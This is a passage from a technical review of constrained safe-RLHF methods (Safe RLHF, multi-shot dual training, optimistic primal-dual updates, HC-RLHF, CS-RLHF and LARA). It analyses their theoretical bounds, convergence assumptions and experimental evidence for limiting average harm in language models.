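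The score may be less reliable on other prompts. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming keywords rather than meaning. In their test, it rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. When Peng and colleagues used the published cost model on different prompts, it rated 91% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The choice of prompts may explain some of this gap, but the gap is so large that the two groups may also have applied the score differently.

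### From the best distribution to a trainable model

The formula for the best distribution $\pi_\lambda$ gives a target that a network can only approximate. Zhang and colleagues study how much this matters. They assume that for any response distribution, some setting of the network's weights comes within $\nu$ of it, measured by the total difference in response probabilities for each prompt and by the difference in KL divergence from the reference model. They call $\nu$ the parametrization gap. If scores are at most $M$ in size, their bounds have the form

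$$\text{duality gap} \le (M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu, \qquad \text{constraint error} \le \sqrt{2L\,(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier (the theorems use slightly different versions of it), and the constraint error is the difference between the trained model's average safety score and that of the best distribution. The constant $L$ bounds the curvature of the dual function, and this curvature equals the variance of the safety score divided by $\beta$. The bound on the error in the objective is also of order $\sqrt{\nu}$.

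The square root makes the second guarantee much weaker. Suppose scores are at most 20 in absolute value with a standard deviation of 10, $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1 and $\nu$ is 0.001. The duality gap is then at most 0.04, but the constraint error could be as large as 9. A duality gap near zero therefore does not show that the trained model nearly meets its limit.

These bounds treat the whole response as one decision, so they don't have the factor for run length that appears in the general bound for limited policy classes. But the length of the response can still affect them through $\nu$. If the network can match each token's probabilities only to within 0.001, the errors over 500 tokens can add up to 0.5.

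Zhang and colleagues compared two training methods. The one-shot method computes the multiplier from the formula for the best distribution, then trains the model with it. Their multi-shot method starts from that multiplier and alternates between training the model and correcting the multiplier using the model's actual safety scores. The one-shot method generally has the tighter bound, but the multi-shot method did better in the tests.

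They measured safety as the improvement in average score over Alpaca-7B, and required improvements of 3 to 9 points. The multi-shot models came closer to every target, while the one-shot models tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. The multi-shot models were also more helpful at the same level of safety. A model could meet its target and still have an unsafe average. On Peng and colleagues' test prompts, Alpaca-7B averaged 6.24, so an improvement of 5 would leave the average at 1.24, on the unsafe side of zero.

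In a second test, they trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to be more helpful while meeting separate targets for harmlessness and humour. The 14 resulting models came close to both targets.

| Required gain in harmlessness | Required gain in humour | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

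Raising the harmlessness target reduced the gain in helpfulness much more than raising the humour target did. Increasing the harmlessness target from 0.20 to 0.70, with almost no change in humour, reduced the gain by 0.51, while increasing the humour target from 0.30 to 1.20 reduced it by 0.15.

### Convergence of the final model

The multi-shot method trains a model for every multiplier it tries, which takes a lot of compute. Safe RLHF updates the model and the multiplier together and can oscillate, like other primal-dual methods. Li and colleagues adapt the optimistic method described earlier, which predicts the next update and corrects for it. They prove that, when optimizing over response distributions, the final policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

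The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a minimum probability. With responses of up to 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that minimum is at most about $10^{-2306}$. For trained networks, the proof also assumes that small changes in the weights change the log-probabilities of responses only slightly, and that the error in each update is bounded. The model then converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the update error and the minimum probability. If the remaining distance shrinks by 1% per step, the accumulated error can reach 200 times the error term for a single step. Li and colleagues show that updating weights is equivalent to updating distributions when each response has its own parameter, a condition that neural networks don't meet.

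In Li and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca-7B, only the multiplier's update was optimistic. It used twice the current violation minus the previous one, so if the average excess fell from 1 to 0.5, the multiplier didn't change. The optimistic version met the safety limit, and the standard version ended up less safe. But Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, with a learning rate ten times the one Peng and colleagues used on the same model. The experiment shows that the optimistic version tolerates large steps better, but not whether it helps at ordinary ones.

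### Confidence tests, fixed penalties and tuning after training

Three newer methods also limit average harm but enforce the limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test before a model is released. CS-RLHF, from Pandit and colleagues, replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a multiplier to choose among its responses.

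| Method | Constraint | Prompts it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Average cost within the limit, with a chosen level of confidence | Same distribution as the held-out test prompts | No unsafe model in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost at most slightly over the limit | Same distribution as the training prompts | More harmless than Safe RLHF in 677 of 1,172 human comparisons, less harmless in 455 |
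| LARA | Average cost within the limit | Same distribution as the calibration prompts | Met the limit on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters |

HC-RLHF trains a model with a safety margin and then measures the harm of its responses to prompts not used in training. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

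A model can meet an average-harm limit with high confidence and still give many unsafe responses. Suppose responses with harm scores above zero are unsafe, and 4,000 test responses have an average score of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% upper confidence bound on the average is about −0.3, so the model passes. If the scores follow a bell curve, 48% of its responses are unsafe. Designers could instead use the same test responses to put a confidence bound on the share that are unsafe.

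The allowed failure rate in the 30 trials was 10%, and none failed. Even if the trials were independent, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. In another test, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits from 0 to −12 while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but this was a single trial.

CS-RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, where $d$ is now the limit on the average cost. This looks similar to RePO's rectified constraint, but it averages before it sets negative values to zero. For the scores −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, the CS-RLHF penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues state that they enforce safety only on average, because they expect a limit on every response to make training brittle.

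Their cost model also reduces offsetting by scoring each response between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer cannot make up for many bad ones. If the limit on the average is 0.1, at most a fifth of responses can score 0.5 or more.

The certificate in the paper's title is a theorem that the average exceeds its limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. For a largest reward of 20 and an allowed excess of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 2,000. If rewards can be negative, as the theorem allows, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed value and don't calculate $R_{\max}$, so the certificate may not apply to their trained models. They also changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the human comparisons don't show which change made the responses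 safer.

LARA's simplest version samples several responses from the model and picks the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$. It chooses $\lambda$ using the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ and a small set of calibration prompts. The average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit.

However, picking the best of several samples differs from drawing from $\pi_\lambda$. Suppose two responses are equally likely and differ by 0.1 in $R - \lambda C$, with $\beta = 0.1$. Drawing from $\pi_\lambda$ gives the better one 73% of the time, but the best of four samples is the better one 94% of the time. The calibrated multiplier therefore may not produce exactly the intended average cost. In LARA's published tests, the calibrated multiplier did meet the limit, and smaller multipliers did not. For versions that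 adjust each token as the model writes, the LARA paper describes the multiplier as a heuristic. It also warns that calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and real users' prompts.

HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Comparisons determine only the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost score for one prompt would fit the data equally well but could change whether the language model meets its cost limit.

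On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harm than any version of LARA, though LARA does not require retraining. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, its scores for best-of-several sampling barely changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the rater. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models they used for evaluation. Another possibility is that a larger multiplier lowers the learned cost more than it lowers actual harm.
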